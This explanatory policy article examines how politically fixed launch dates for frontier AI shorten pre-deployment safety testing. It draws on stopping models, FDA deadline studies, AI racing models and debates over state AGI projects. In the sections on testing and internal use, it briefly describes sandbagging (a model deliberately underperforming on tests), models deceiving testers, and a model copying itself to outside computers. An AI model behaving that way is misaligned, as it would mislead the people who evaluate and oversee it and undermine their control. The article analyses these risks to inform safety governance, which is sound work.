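# Politically timed frontier AI releases and shortened safety testing

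## What a politically timed AI release is, and what testing should come before it

A politically timed AI release is the launch of an AI system on a date chosen for its political meaning, such as an election, a summit or a national anniversary. This is a safety concern because testing an advanced system takes weeks, some of that work can't be sped up, and the date may arrive before testing is finished.

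A politically timed milestone is an announcement, demonstration or deployment whose date somebody picks to suit an occasion. Suppose a head of government wants to unveil a state-built AI model at a summit six weeks away, but the testers say they need ten weeks. If the leader won't wait, the testers might shorten or narrow their work, or put part of it off until after the launch. This is compressed testing, and it raises the residual risk, which is the chance that a serious flaw remains after the testing done so far. Alternatively, the organisers might replace the launch with a ten-minute demonstration, or the national AI system with a chatbot for one ministry. An achievement that officials redefine as something smaller so that they can declare it on time is a narrowed milestone. This can be deceptive, but it is often the safest way to keep a date.

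### What a state project might look like

A state AGI effort is a programme in which a government builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), funds and directs its development, or controls its release. AGI is AI meant to match or exceed people at most intellectual work. No government was publicly known to be running a full programme of this kind in late 2026, but the idea has some official support. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

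A government effort to build an AI model could take several forms. In a state laboratory, a government institution trains the model, from the beginning or after taking over a company's unfinished project. In a funded consortium, the government coordinates several public or private laboratories in one project. A directed company builds the model on its own premises, under a government contract or legal compulsion.

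The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated the probabilities of these forms at a forecasting workshop, reported in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy assumed that the first system able to speed up AI research tenfold would appear in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. Grouping the workshop's finer categories gives 14% for a consortium, 12% for a single company under contract or compulsion, and 8% for a government laboratory (including nationalisation). These estimates are uncertain, since the participants' 90% intervals ran on average from 11% to 61%, and hardly anyone changed their estimate after three hours of discussion. The 34% covers only cases where the government decides when training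 starts and stops and also acquires the finished model. A government could choose the launch date of a private company's model without meeting both conditions, so political control over a release is presumably more likely than 34%.

Other writers also doubt that full state ownership will happen. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls a fully state-run project very unlikely because of cost, legal obstacles, state capacity and ideology, and expects a public-private partnership instead. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) says the United States is "not close to formal nationalization". It argues that Beijing has so many ways to steer its AI companies that it has little need to seize them.

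The project's form affects who holds release authority, meaning whose approval the project needs before it deploys a system. In a state laboratory, the chain of command ends with a politician. A company is partly outside that chain and can refuse. In early 2026, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, kept two limits on military use (no mass surveillance of Americans, no fully autonomous weapons) despite pressure from the Pentagon. An override is a political superior's decision to release a system that the testers have not cleared.

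Governments can also restrict access to a model. In June 2026, US officials had Anthropic temporarily restrict Fable 5, a public model the company considered ready, because they believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review concludes from the episode that nobody had settled who may release, delay or restrict a frontier model in the United States.

### Five acts that people call a release

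In an announcement, a government says that a model exists or is coming. Nobody gains access to the model, and the government can retract the statement with some embarrassment. In a demonstration, the government shows the model working on tasks that its own staff have chosen. If the computer running the model has no connection to outside networks, the danger is small, but the audience learns little about how the model behaves when outsiders set the tasks.

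Internal use, in which the developer or the government lets its own staff use the model, carries real risk, even though it can look like another round of testing. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a thief could steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone who has them run the model), or that its own developers could misuse it. A sufficiently capable model might even copy itself to outside computers before training ends. Officials can switch off a model in internal use, but that does not recover stolen weights or undo what the model has already done.

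The law regulates this stage less. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties apply mainly when a developer releases a system externally, and that internal use also escapes the public scrutiny that often makes companies fix visible faults. This gap could matter a great deal for a state project, which may only ever use its system internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, considers it possible that companies will stop releasing their most capable systems to outsiders. A defence ministry could switch on a model on a national anniversary, with cameras present, without ever releasing it as most rules define release.

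In a restricted deployment, the developer gives access only to outsiders it has chosen. Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The developer knows who these users are and can revoke their access.

A public release makes the system available to anyone, and its two forms differ greatly in how far the developer can reverse them. If the model stays on computers the developer owns or rents and people use it over the internet, the developer can patch, restrict or withdraw it, as the Fable 5 episode showed, but can't undo harm users have already done. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy, run it privately and pass it on. The developer can't recall those copies, and their owners can retrain them to remove the safeguards. *A Framework for the Private Governance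 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that monitoring the use of such models is often infeasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reflects the same loss of control. Developers who sign it promise to protect a model's weights until they securely delete or publish them, because protecting them after publication would serve no purpose.

The Code also lists staged release as an example of a safety measure. Staged release means widening access in steps that each depend on test results, for instance by starting with vetted users and holding back the weights. For the leader with six weeks, the order of the steps matters most. The leader could announce the model at the summit, or demonstrate it on an isolated machine, without limiting any later choices, but publishing the weights there would immediately rule out most of them.

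### The assessment, step by step

A pre-deployment risk assessment is the set of tests, outside reviews and written judgements of risk that a developer should complete before putting a system into use. The European Commission's Code describes one in detail. The Code is voluntary and is meant for companies that sell models in the European Union, not for governments. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects in testing. The seven steps below follow the Code, though it does not present them as a list of seven.

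The work begins when the developers freeze the model, so that everyone tests the same thing. The Code doesn't name this step, but one of its rules has the same effect. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the case for its safety, the developer must fully assess the changed version before releasing it. The team also needs to set its pass marks by this point. The Code calls for measurable risk levels with a safety margin, and a team that sets them after seeing the results, with a summit approaching, will be tempted to choose levels that let the model pass.

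Testers then look for dangerous capabilities. The Code names four areas that every signatory must cover: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation of people on a large scale; and loss of human control over the model. A quick set of questions will not do, because a model may fail when asked plainly and succeed with better tools or a little extra training. Testers must therefore try at least as hard as the attackers they worry about. The Code says that each evaluation team needs time to design, debug, run and analyse its tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. That is four weeks, two thirds of the time before the imagined summit. (What laboratories really take is another matter.)

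Safeguards, the measures meant to stop users from reaching a model's dangerous capabilities, need their own tests. These safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Testers try to defeat them with trick prompts and retraining, and record how often they succeed.

Further tests check whether the model deceives its testers or acts without permission. One form of deception is sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, so that it looks less capable than it is. If testers find signs of sandbagging, the earlier capability results are much less reliable, even if they ran those tests carefully.

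Outside reviewers then run their own tests. The Code requires independent evaluators unless the new model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. Its example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days, so a project that starts looking six weeks before a summit would spend about four of them on the search. The first exception will rarely apply to a national showpiece, because the model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and a government planning an unveiling probably wants record scores.

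The project next records why it judges the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions would make it unacceptable. The Code also calls for an account of how the developer decided to proceed and whether outside parties, including governments, influenced the decision. In a state project, an honest account would include the leader's deadline.

The last step is sign-off. Under the Code, a developer may go ahead only after finding the risks acceptable, and the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. The Code does not address cases where a head of government wants the model shown at a public event.

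Some of these steps can overlap. Teams can test for cyber and biological risks at the same time, and outside reviewers can work alongside internal staff once the model version is frozen. Other steps can't start until the previous one is finished, as a hypothetical ten-week plan shows.

| Weeks | Work | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeze the model, fix the pass marks, give reviewers access | The end of training |
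| 2–5 | Test for dangerous capabilities and deception, inside and outside the project | A frozen version |
| 6–8 | Complete the safeguards and attack them | Capability results, which show how strong the safeguards must be |
| 9 | Write the judgement | All the test results |
| 10 | Review and sign off | The written judgement |

On this plan, the summit comes after only one week of work on safeguards. The leader would know roughly what the model can do but have almost no evidence on whether anyone can stop people from misusing it. More staff and computers might shorten weeks 2 to 5, as might reusing test results from earlier versions, which the Code allows if they still apply. But the team would still have to build the safeguards before testing them against attack. The plan also assumes that the model and its safeguards pass every test. If the safeguards fail, repairing and retesting them would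 extend the ten weeks to perhaps thirteen. It would take longer if the repair involved retraining the model, because some capability results would no longer hold.

Developers must complete the full safety assessment before release, but they can submit part of the report afterward. Although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that the report is due before release, the Code itself allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the EU's AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and receives an interim version that includes the reasons for proceeding.

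### Which dates can move

The leader's options also depend on the kind of date. Elections and anniversaries are the hardest to work around. A prime minister can sometimes choose when to call an election, but can't move it once the date is set, and no government can postpone the anniversary of its country's founding. A project that is even a week late misses the occasion. If testing runs late, the leader can change only the content of the event, so the natural solution is to narrow the milestone.

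Several governments agree on a summit's date, so one of them can rarely change it alone. The agenda is easier to change. A host who planned to launch a model there can instead present the test results so far or announce a later launch, and the other leaders will still come. But diplomacy can add pressure to launch at the summit if the model is meant to impress a rival who will attend.

Deadlines that a government sets for itself are the easiest to change. They often appear in executive orders, such as the one behind the Genesis Mission, a US Energy Department programme to use AI in science, and the president who signed such an order can replace it with another. In late May 2026, for example, the White House pulled back an executive order on the government's role in releasing frontier models and then issued a slightly modified one. Extending a deadline may draw criticism from opponents and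 damages the government's credibility somewhat, but it does not require moving an election or getting another country to agree.

A government can avoid shortening safety tests by using an event-based schedule, which sets the release date only after the model has passed named tests. If the government imposed the deadline on itself, it would need to do little more than redraft the order. If the deadline is tied to a summit or an election, the leader would have to leave the launch off the programme until the testers had finished.

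## Models of how a fixed date shortens testing

Testers of a new AI system are often looking for a flaw that may not exist. Each day of testing that finds nothing makes the flaw less likely but never rules it out, so someone has to decide when to stop testing and release the system. Economists call this an optimal stopping problem. A simple version shows how much safety a project gives up by releasing on a date chosen in advance.

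### What a clean day of testing is worth

Let p be the probability, before testing starts, that the system has a serious flaw. Let λ (lambda) be the daily rate at which testing finds the flaw if it is there. An existing flaw then has a chance of e^(−λt) of escaping t days of testing, where e is about 2.718. If the testers have found nothing after t days, the residual risk is

p·e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λt))

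The top of the fraction is the chance that the system has the flaw and the testers missed it. The bottom is that chance plus the chance that the system doesn't have the flaw.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 0.10 and λ is 0.03. Out of 10,000 such projects, 1,000 have the flaw. After 30 days the testers have found it in 593 of them and missed it in 407, so 9,407 projects have a clean record, and 4.3% of those are flawed. After 90 days the testers have missed 67, and the residual risk is 0.7%. The first month of testing removes 5.7 percentage points of risk, the second 2.5 and the third 1.1, so losing a month adds much more risk to a short test programme than to a long one. If the leader has a summit in six weeks and the testers want ten weeks, launching at the summit raises the risk from 1.3% to 3.1%.

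The formula optimistically assumes that testers will find any flaw given enough time. A sandbagging model may have flaws that the available tests never find. If 2 of the 10 percentage points of initial risk came from such flaws, 90 clean days would leave a residual risk of 2.7%. More days of the same tests would hardly lower it, so the project would need better tests as well as more time.

### A bonus that expires

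The leader gets a political bonus, B, in votes or prestige, only if the system launches by the chosen date. If the flaw causes harm H, the leader bears only a share of it, s, perhaps because the harm appears after the leader has left office or falls on people in other countries. Earlier release also gives the public some ordinary benefit, G. The leader is assumed to receive the same share s of that benefit, and the bonus is assumed to be worth nothing to the public.

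Say the date falls on day 30 and the alternative is to test until day 90. Of the 9,407 projects with a clean record on day 30, another 60 days would expose the flaw in 340, or 3.6%. Waiting therefore saves the public 0.036H on average and costs it G. The public should want the launch on day 30 only if G is larger than 0.036H. The leader compares B + sG with s × 0.036H, and dividing both sides by s shows that the leader launches if

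G + B/s > 0.036H

The leader acts as though the early launch were worth B/s more than it is worth to the public. Suppose H is 1,000 units, G is 10, B is 5 and s is one tenth. Waiting saves the public 36 units of expected harm and loses it 10 units of benefit, so the public is 26 units better off if the leader waits. But the leader sees a gain of 6 units from launching (the bonus of 5 plus a tenth of G) against 3.6 units of extra harm, and launches. Without the bonus, the leader would see a gain of only 1 unit and would wait.

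Because B is divided by s, a modest bonus is enough to change the decision when s is small. Without a bonus, s cancels out, and even a leader who bears very little of the harm wants what the public wants.

Early release can also be best for both the leader and the public. If the flaw could do only 100 units of harm, waiting would prevent 3.6 units of harm but lose 10 units of benefit, so nobody should wait, whatever the date. The same holds if G is very large, for instance because the system finds weaknesses in hospital software that attackers are already exploiting. A fixed date also does no damage if it falls late enough. In the original example, if the 10 units of benefit accrue evenly over the 60 days, testing until about day 100 is best for the public, so an anniversary on day 120 would give the leader no reason to shorten testing.

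### What models of drug approval add

Drug regulators face a similar choice. In *Protection without Capture*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004) models it as an optimal stopping problem for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He assumes that the agency guards a reputation for protecting the public and can't reverse an approval without some loss. The agency knows how well the drug works but has to learn how dangerous it is from trials, where the harm observed depends partly on chance. Patients who want the drug and the firm that makes it press for an early decision. The agency is risk-neutral, meaning it cares about expected harm but not about uncertainty itself.

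On these assumptions, a sensible agency waits to approve a drug even after the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, because more trials might show that approval would be a mistake, and it can't easily take an approval back. The value of waiting shrinks as the agency learns more. For AI, this suggests that testers should demand a larger margin of safety before a government publishes a model's weights than before it opens a service that it can switch off.

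One of Carpenter's results is that firms that submit many drugs can expect quicker approvals, even if their safety record is below average, because the agency is less uncertain about them. In-house testers who have examined a national laboratory's last five models might pass the sixth quickly for the same reason.

Carpenter and Grimmer (2007), in *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, add a deadline. Their regulator receives a bonus only if it approves the product by a set date, much like the political bonus above. Because the bonus is finite, the regulator can still let the date pass without approving a product that looks bad. Evidence of benefit builds up gradually, while evidence of danger can also arrive as sudden bad events, such as a patient's liver failure. If a product causes such events at rate λ, the chance of seeing none by time t is again e^(−λt).

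Before the deadline, the bonus lowers the standard of evidence that the regulator demands. Once the date passes, the standard jumps back up, and a product that had almost met the lower standard falls well short of the higher one. So approvals become most likely just before the deadline and fall to almost none just after it. Statisticians can look for this clustering in real approvals. Carpenter and Grimmer also conclude that flexible deadlines speed up decisions and cause additional errors. The regulator in their model learns more slowly about rare disasters than about everyday performance. The same is probably true of AI, where testers can collect benchmark scores every day but the worst failures may appear once in months. The leader would therefore learn a lot from a shortened programme about how good the system is, and much less about how badly it can fail.

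Deadlines can also help in this model. A regulator may value time differently from the citizens it serves, and if it is too slow, a deadline can bring its decisions closer to what those citizens want. An AI testing team might also wait too long if it would be blamed for any accident but get no credit for a launch.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because the FDA doesn't make the drugs it approves, and its reputation suffers if it approves a bad one. In a state AGI effort, the same politician may pay for the system, want it by a certain date and make the final decision on its release. That politician has more to gain from meeting the date than Carpenter's regulator, and may have less to fear from a flaw. The politician may also resist withdrawing the system after launching it publicly. Carpenter and Grimmer note that regulators avoid reopening a risky decision because doing so would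 publicise the mistake.

### How testing can suffer without an order to cut it

In the models so far, the leader deliberately chooses between the date and the tests. A fixed date can also weaken testing without such a choice. The arguments for this are about how projects work, and their numbers are again illustrative.

Testing comes last, so it absorbs the delays of everything before it. Suppose a project plans 21 months to build and train a model and three months to test it before a national anniversary. If training overruns by two months, or about 10%, the anniversary doesn't move, so the testers have one month left and the residual risk rises from 0.7% to 4.3%. To bring the risk back to 0.7%, they would have to find flaws three times as fast, with a λ of 0.09. More staff could provide only part of that increase. By the time the leader hears about the problem, the invitations have probably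 gone out, and insisting on full testing means cancelling the event.

Testers who report to the person responsible for the launch may soften or withhold what they find, even if they never lie. A tester might call a serious fault "moderate", and a manager might leave a moderate fault out of the summary. If three managers in a chain each pass on 80% of the bad findings, only about half reach the leader. The table shows the true residual risk when the leader has heard of no flaws, first with honest reporting, then with some flaws that tests can't find, and finally with half of the findings missing.

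| Days of testing | Honest reports, every flaw findable | Honest reports, a fifth of the initial risk unfindable | Every flaw findable, half of findings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 4.3% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| 60 | 1.8% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| 90 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 5.6% |

If half of the findings are left out of the reports, 90 days of testing leave more risk than 30 days of honest testing. More time could not bring the risk below 5.3%, because the testers already know about most of the remaining flaws. The leader, who trusts the reports, believes the risk is 0.7%. Postponing the launch would therefore do little good unless the findings also reached someone who could act on them, which is why proposed remedies often concern whom the testers answer to.

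Testers are more tempted to stay silent about a flaw as the launch date approaches. The project can repair a flaw they find in the second week, but if they find it in the ninth, they may have to tell a head of government that there will be no launch. Testers who expect blame for an accident, however, have reason to exaggerate flaws. Which pressure is stronger depends on what happens to people who delay a launch and to people who miss a flaw. In a secret project, the public may never hear about a missed flaw, so testers have less of the fear for their reputation that keeps Carpenter's regulator careful.

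The leader can also keep the date by replacing the launch with a smaller milestone, such as a demonstration on an isolated machine. In the example with the bonus of 5, launching on day 30 leaves the leader 2.4 units better off than waiting until day 90. If the demonstration would earn a bonus of more than 2.4 units, just under half the full bonus, even a selfish leader does better to give the demonstration and let the tests run.

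That calculation assumes that the demonstration carries almost no risk and takes nobody away from testing. But the engineers who rehearse it may be the ones who should be repairing the safeguards. It may also be awkward to keep testing a system that the leader has just declared a success. Narrowing also makes the outcome harder for outsiders to interpret, since a government that met its date may have skipped tests or delivered less than it promised.

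### Racing against other developers

The discussion so far has not involved competitors, but the best-known model of haste in AI development deals only with competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

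A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", e, which runs from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices. If there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

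With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces their risk to zero. The risk is higher when teams can see each other's capability. For the two fully hostile teams, it rises from 50% to 67%, because the leading team cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually lowers the risk. But when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, an extra team can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

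The percentages depend on the strong assumptions that safety always slows a team down, that there is a single winner, and that every disaster is equally bad. The formulas also require at least two teams. A lone team would win however careful it was, so in this model it would have no reason to accept any risk. The model also has no dates, so it leaves out any pressure an election might put on a lone team.

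### The argument that a state project could wait

If AI companies rush because of their rivals, a government could remove much of that pressure by merging them into one project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI company researcher, makes this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it for safety. It might pause for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power from building stronger models to making them controllable. A two-year lead over China would leave enough time to do both, but a two-month lead would be too short for either.

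*Situational Awareness* argues in its chapter *IV. The Project* that private companies can't easily use a national lead to pause, because any company that stops alone loses its place to a competitor. They would all have to agree to stop together. A single project could pause without such an agreement. It could also use the intelligence services to protect the model's weights, so that a theft doesn't suddenly erase the lead. Carpenter makes a related observation about drugs, that delay can cripple a start-up while an established firm absorbs the cost. By that logic, a government should be the most patient developer, because it doesn't need to please investors or win customers.

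Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would handle the job competently. He describes a project that gets ambiguous safety results. The people running it are considering whether to delay the next training run by three months when they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Merging the American companies would not have removed the competition from China.

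Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging Western projects probably wouldn't reduce racing by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Rivalry also has some benefits, since competitors examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead and so allow a later pause, but China might respond by centralising its own effort or trying harder to steal the model. The note finds the overall effect on US–China racing unclear and tentatively opposes a single project, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power.

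Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more pessimistic in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to sabotage any state project that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), through hacking or even attacks on its data centres. They also fear that officials in such a contest would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. In the stopping model above, reaching Compton's figure would take about 350 clean days, nearly four times the 90 days in the example. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could also delay superintelligence, so the rivalry they describe could slow development as well as hasten it. But if the launch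 date were public, rivals would know how long they had left to act.

### Where the two predictions part

The dispute is about what is lost by waiting. For Aschenbrenner, the project loses ground to a competitor, so a longer lead makes waiting less harmful. In the stopping model, waiting too long forfeits a bonus that expires on a certain day. The leader in that example had no rivals and still launched on day 30. A two-year lead would have made no difference, because the bonus would still have expired on the anniversary. The claim that a state project has more time therefore assumes that whoever holds release authority loses little by missing the date.

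That assumption is reasonable for some projects. A laboratory that works in secret and has promised nothing has no audience to disappoint, so with a long lead it has a good chance of testing properly. Aschenbrenner points out that even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, although he advises against repeating that level of secrecy. The assumption fails for a project that a president has announced on television as the way to beat China. Forethought warns that a project founded for that purpose may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even if its lead is longer than separate companies would have had. A merger could therefore reduce commercial pressure while raising the political bonus, and the models provide no way to determine which change would be larger.

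Other proposals would gain time through agreement between rivals. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would spread development over perhaps a decade. This would ease the race with foreign competitors, which a purely American merger can't do. But it wouldn't change any country's election calendar, and a treaty that set dates for each stage of development would add new deadlines.

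Secrecy lowers the bonus, but it also shuts out the competitors, journalists and outside researchers who might notice a withheld finding. A secret project could take its full 90 days and still release a system with the 5.6% risk in the last column of the table.

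## Statistical studies of deadlines and safety

Carpenter and Grimmer's model predicts that a regulator with a deadline will approve many products just before it, and that these approvals are more likely to be mistakes. Drug regulators have made enough decisions for researchers to test both predictions. Evidence from Chinese coal mines suggests that a political date can instead make officials more careful, at least for a few weeks.

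### Drugs approved just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limits on its reviews of new drugs. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines for nine out of ten reviews. It had six months to review a "priority" drug, which fills a gap in treatment or improves significantly on existing drugs, and 12 months for a standard one. In 1997 the limit for standard drugs fell to ten months. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets, but it had much less reason to hurry a drug that was already late. The deadlines brought patients new drugs sooner. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

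In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline than among drugs it approved at other times. The FDA objected that the data contained errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted mistakes in a letter to the journal but kept his conclusion, and said that the FDA's own records also had errors. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, reported by Fierce Healthcare, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

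These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The ten-point gap has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus eight points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But with so few drugs, small errors in the data could change that conclusion. If corrections had moved four of the 13 troubled drugs into the other group, the rates would have been about 11% and 7%, a difference chance could easily have produced.

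Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data. They first studied the timing of approvals, using 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it hadn't yet approved. By their estimates, a priority drug under the six-month deadline was eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and the likelihood then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. The estimates for months seven and nine were also high, so the decline was less regular than the model predicts.

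For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the original deadline and in month 10 under the deadline that replaced it. This is good evidence that the deadline caused the peak, because it is hard to think of anything else that would have moved it by the same two months. However, the drop after month 10 was not statistically significant.

To study safety, Carpenter and colleagues took 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006 and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease each drug treats, whether it had priority, how many drugs for that disease already existed, how many drugs the company had previously brought to market, and the year. The table gives their results, with 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors they report.

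| What happened after approval | Near-deadline drugs relative to others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning (the most serious kind on a US drug label) | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A form of the drug discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of other drugs later received a black-box warning, 3.3 times the odds would mean that about 15% of near-deadline drugs did. The estimate for withdrawals is the most alarming but by far the least certain, because withdrawals are rare. The last result could easily be due to chance.

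The review deadline shortens the time the FDA has to study clinical trial results and decide what to tell doctors, but not the trials themselves, which companies finish before they apply. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise drug labels at the end of reviews and of too little time to consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found some support for this. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed before deadlines were introduced. Near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely than other drugs to go before a committee, but that difference was significant in only one of two models. The work at the end seems to have suffered most, as in the earlier overrun example.

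### Whether the hurry caused the harm

One innocent explanation for these results is that difficult drugs take longer to review. If a drug works well and has few side effects, reviewers may approve it in month five. If it works but a few trial patients had liver damage, they may argue about it until the deadline forces a decision. The second drug would probably have caused more safety problems later even if the reviewers had taken another year.

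Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this bias by matching each near-deadline drug with others that had similar recorded characteristics. None of their checks produced a significant result in the opposite direction. But the matching couldn't account for how worried the reviewers were, because nobody had recorded that. The researchers acknowledge that a study of past decisions can't eliminate this kind of bias.

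FDA staff members Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli went further in their criticism in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result) and its data contained several clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding such variables, they found that the link with safety was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

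A second FDA study had similar results. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, examined 219 drugs from the agency's internal database. By July 2016, 11 had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed (or "black-box") warnings. Mezher (2017) reports in *FDA Officials* that how close the approval came to the review deadline did not predict either outcome. Priority drugs were about three and a half times as likely as others to receive a new boxed warning, but Schick, Miller and colleagues note that doctors accept more risk in drugs for serious diseases.

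This second study is too small to settle the matter. Even if near-deadline approval doubled the risk of a boxed warning, a study with 219 drugs and 30 warnings would miss the effect about half the time. This rough calculation assumes that 28% of the drugs were approved near the deadline, as in the corrected 2008 figures. The study would be even less likely to detect a doubling of withdrawals, since there were only 11.

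Both sides had a position to defend, so a third team's study is useful. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 safety events, and near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times as many as others, with a 95% range of 1.19 to 3.05. Nearly half of the events were safety communications, which the FDA's study didn't count, and this may explain part of the disagreement. Only three were withdrawals, so the study provides almost no evidence on those.

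Downing and colleagues also found that drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many safety events as other drugs. If speed alone were dangerous, the quickly reviewed drugs should have had more. Presumably many of them were easy to assess, which supports the critics' view that how hard a drug is to assess explains part of the pattern.

The evidence that approvals bunch before deadlines holds up well. Critics at the FDA disputed the link with safety rather than the bunching, and the peak's move from month 12 to month ten is hard to explain without the deadline. Drugs approved just before a deadline probably have somewhat more safety problems, perhaps up to twice as many, but it is unclear how much of the difference the deadline causes. The sevenfold figure for withdrawals is too uncertain to rely on. Even if the deadlines caused harm, they may have been good for patients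 overall, because earlier access to a useful drug also saves lives. Carpenter and colleagues accept this possibility.

### Month-ends, Decembers and national holidays

The FDA's review clock starts when a company applies, so decisions on difficult drugs naturally tend to come near the deadline. The end of the month is unrelated to how long a drug has been under review, so calendar dates are a useful second test of the effect of deadlines. They also more closely resemble the anniversaries and elections that might hurry an AI release.

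Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) that drug approvals surge at month-ends, in December and before major national holidays. In their data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of all approvals came in December, more than twice the roughly 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. The drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths.

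Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials want to finish a certain amount of work before a natural break, and review it less strictly to get it done. The American Economic Association calls this "desk-clearing" behaviour in its summary. On this explanation, approvals can surge without a minister demanding them by New Year's Eve. Cohen and colleagues report that the surges occur even without quotas, explicit incentives or the end of a financial year.

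Three features of the pattern suggest that rushed approval, rather than differences in the drugs themselves, caused the safety problems. First, approvals surge before each country's own holidays. If companies around the world finished their riskier drugs in the autumn, that might explain a rise everywhere in December, but not a rise before a holiday that only one country celebrates. Second, approvals also surge at the end of each month, which seasonal habits in the drug industry can't easily explain. Third, the safety problems were worst among the drugs that regulators had rushed most, as one would expect if rushing caused them.

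This evidence is stronger than that from the FDA studies, although some doubts remain. Companies can time an application so that the review should end in December, and those that do may differ from others. Reviewers also choose which files to clear before a holiday. If they chose the easy ones, the holiday drugs should have been safer than average, so the real effect of rushing would be larger than the estimate. But they might instead have cleared the files that had waited longest, which are probably the hardest. Reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug, so a popular drug will have more reports even if it is no more dangerous.

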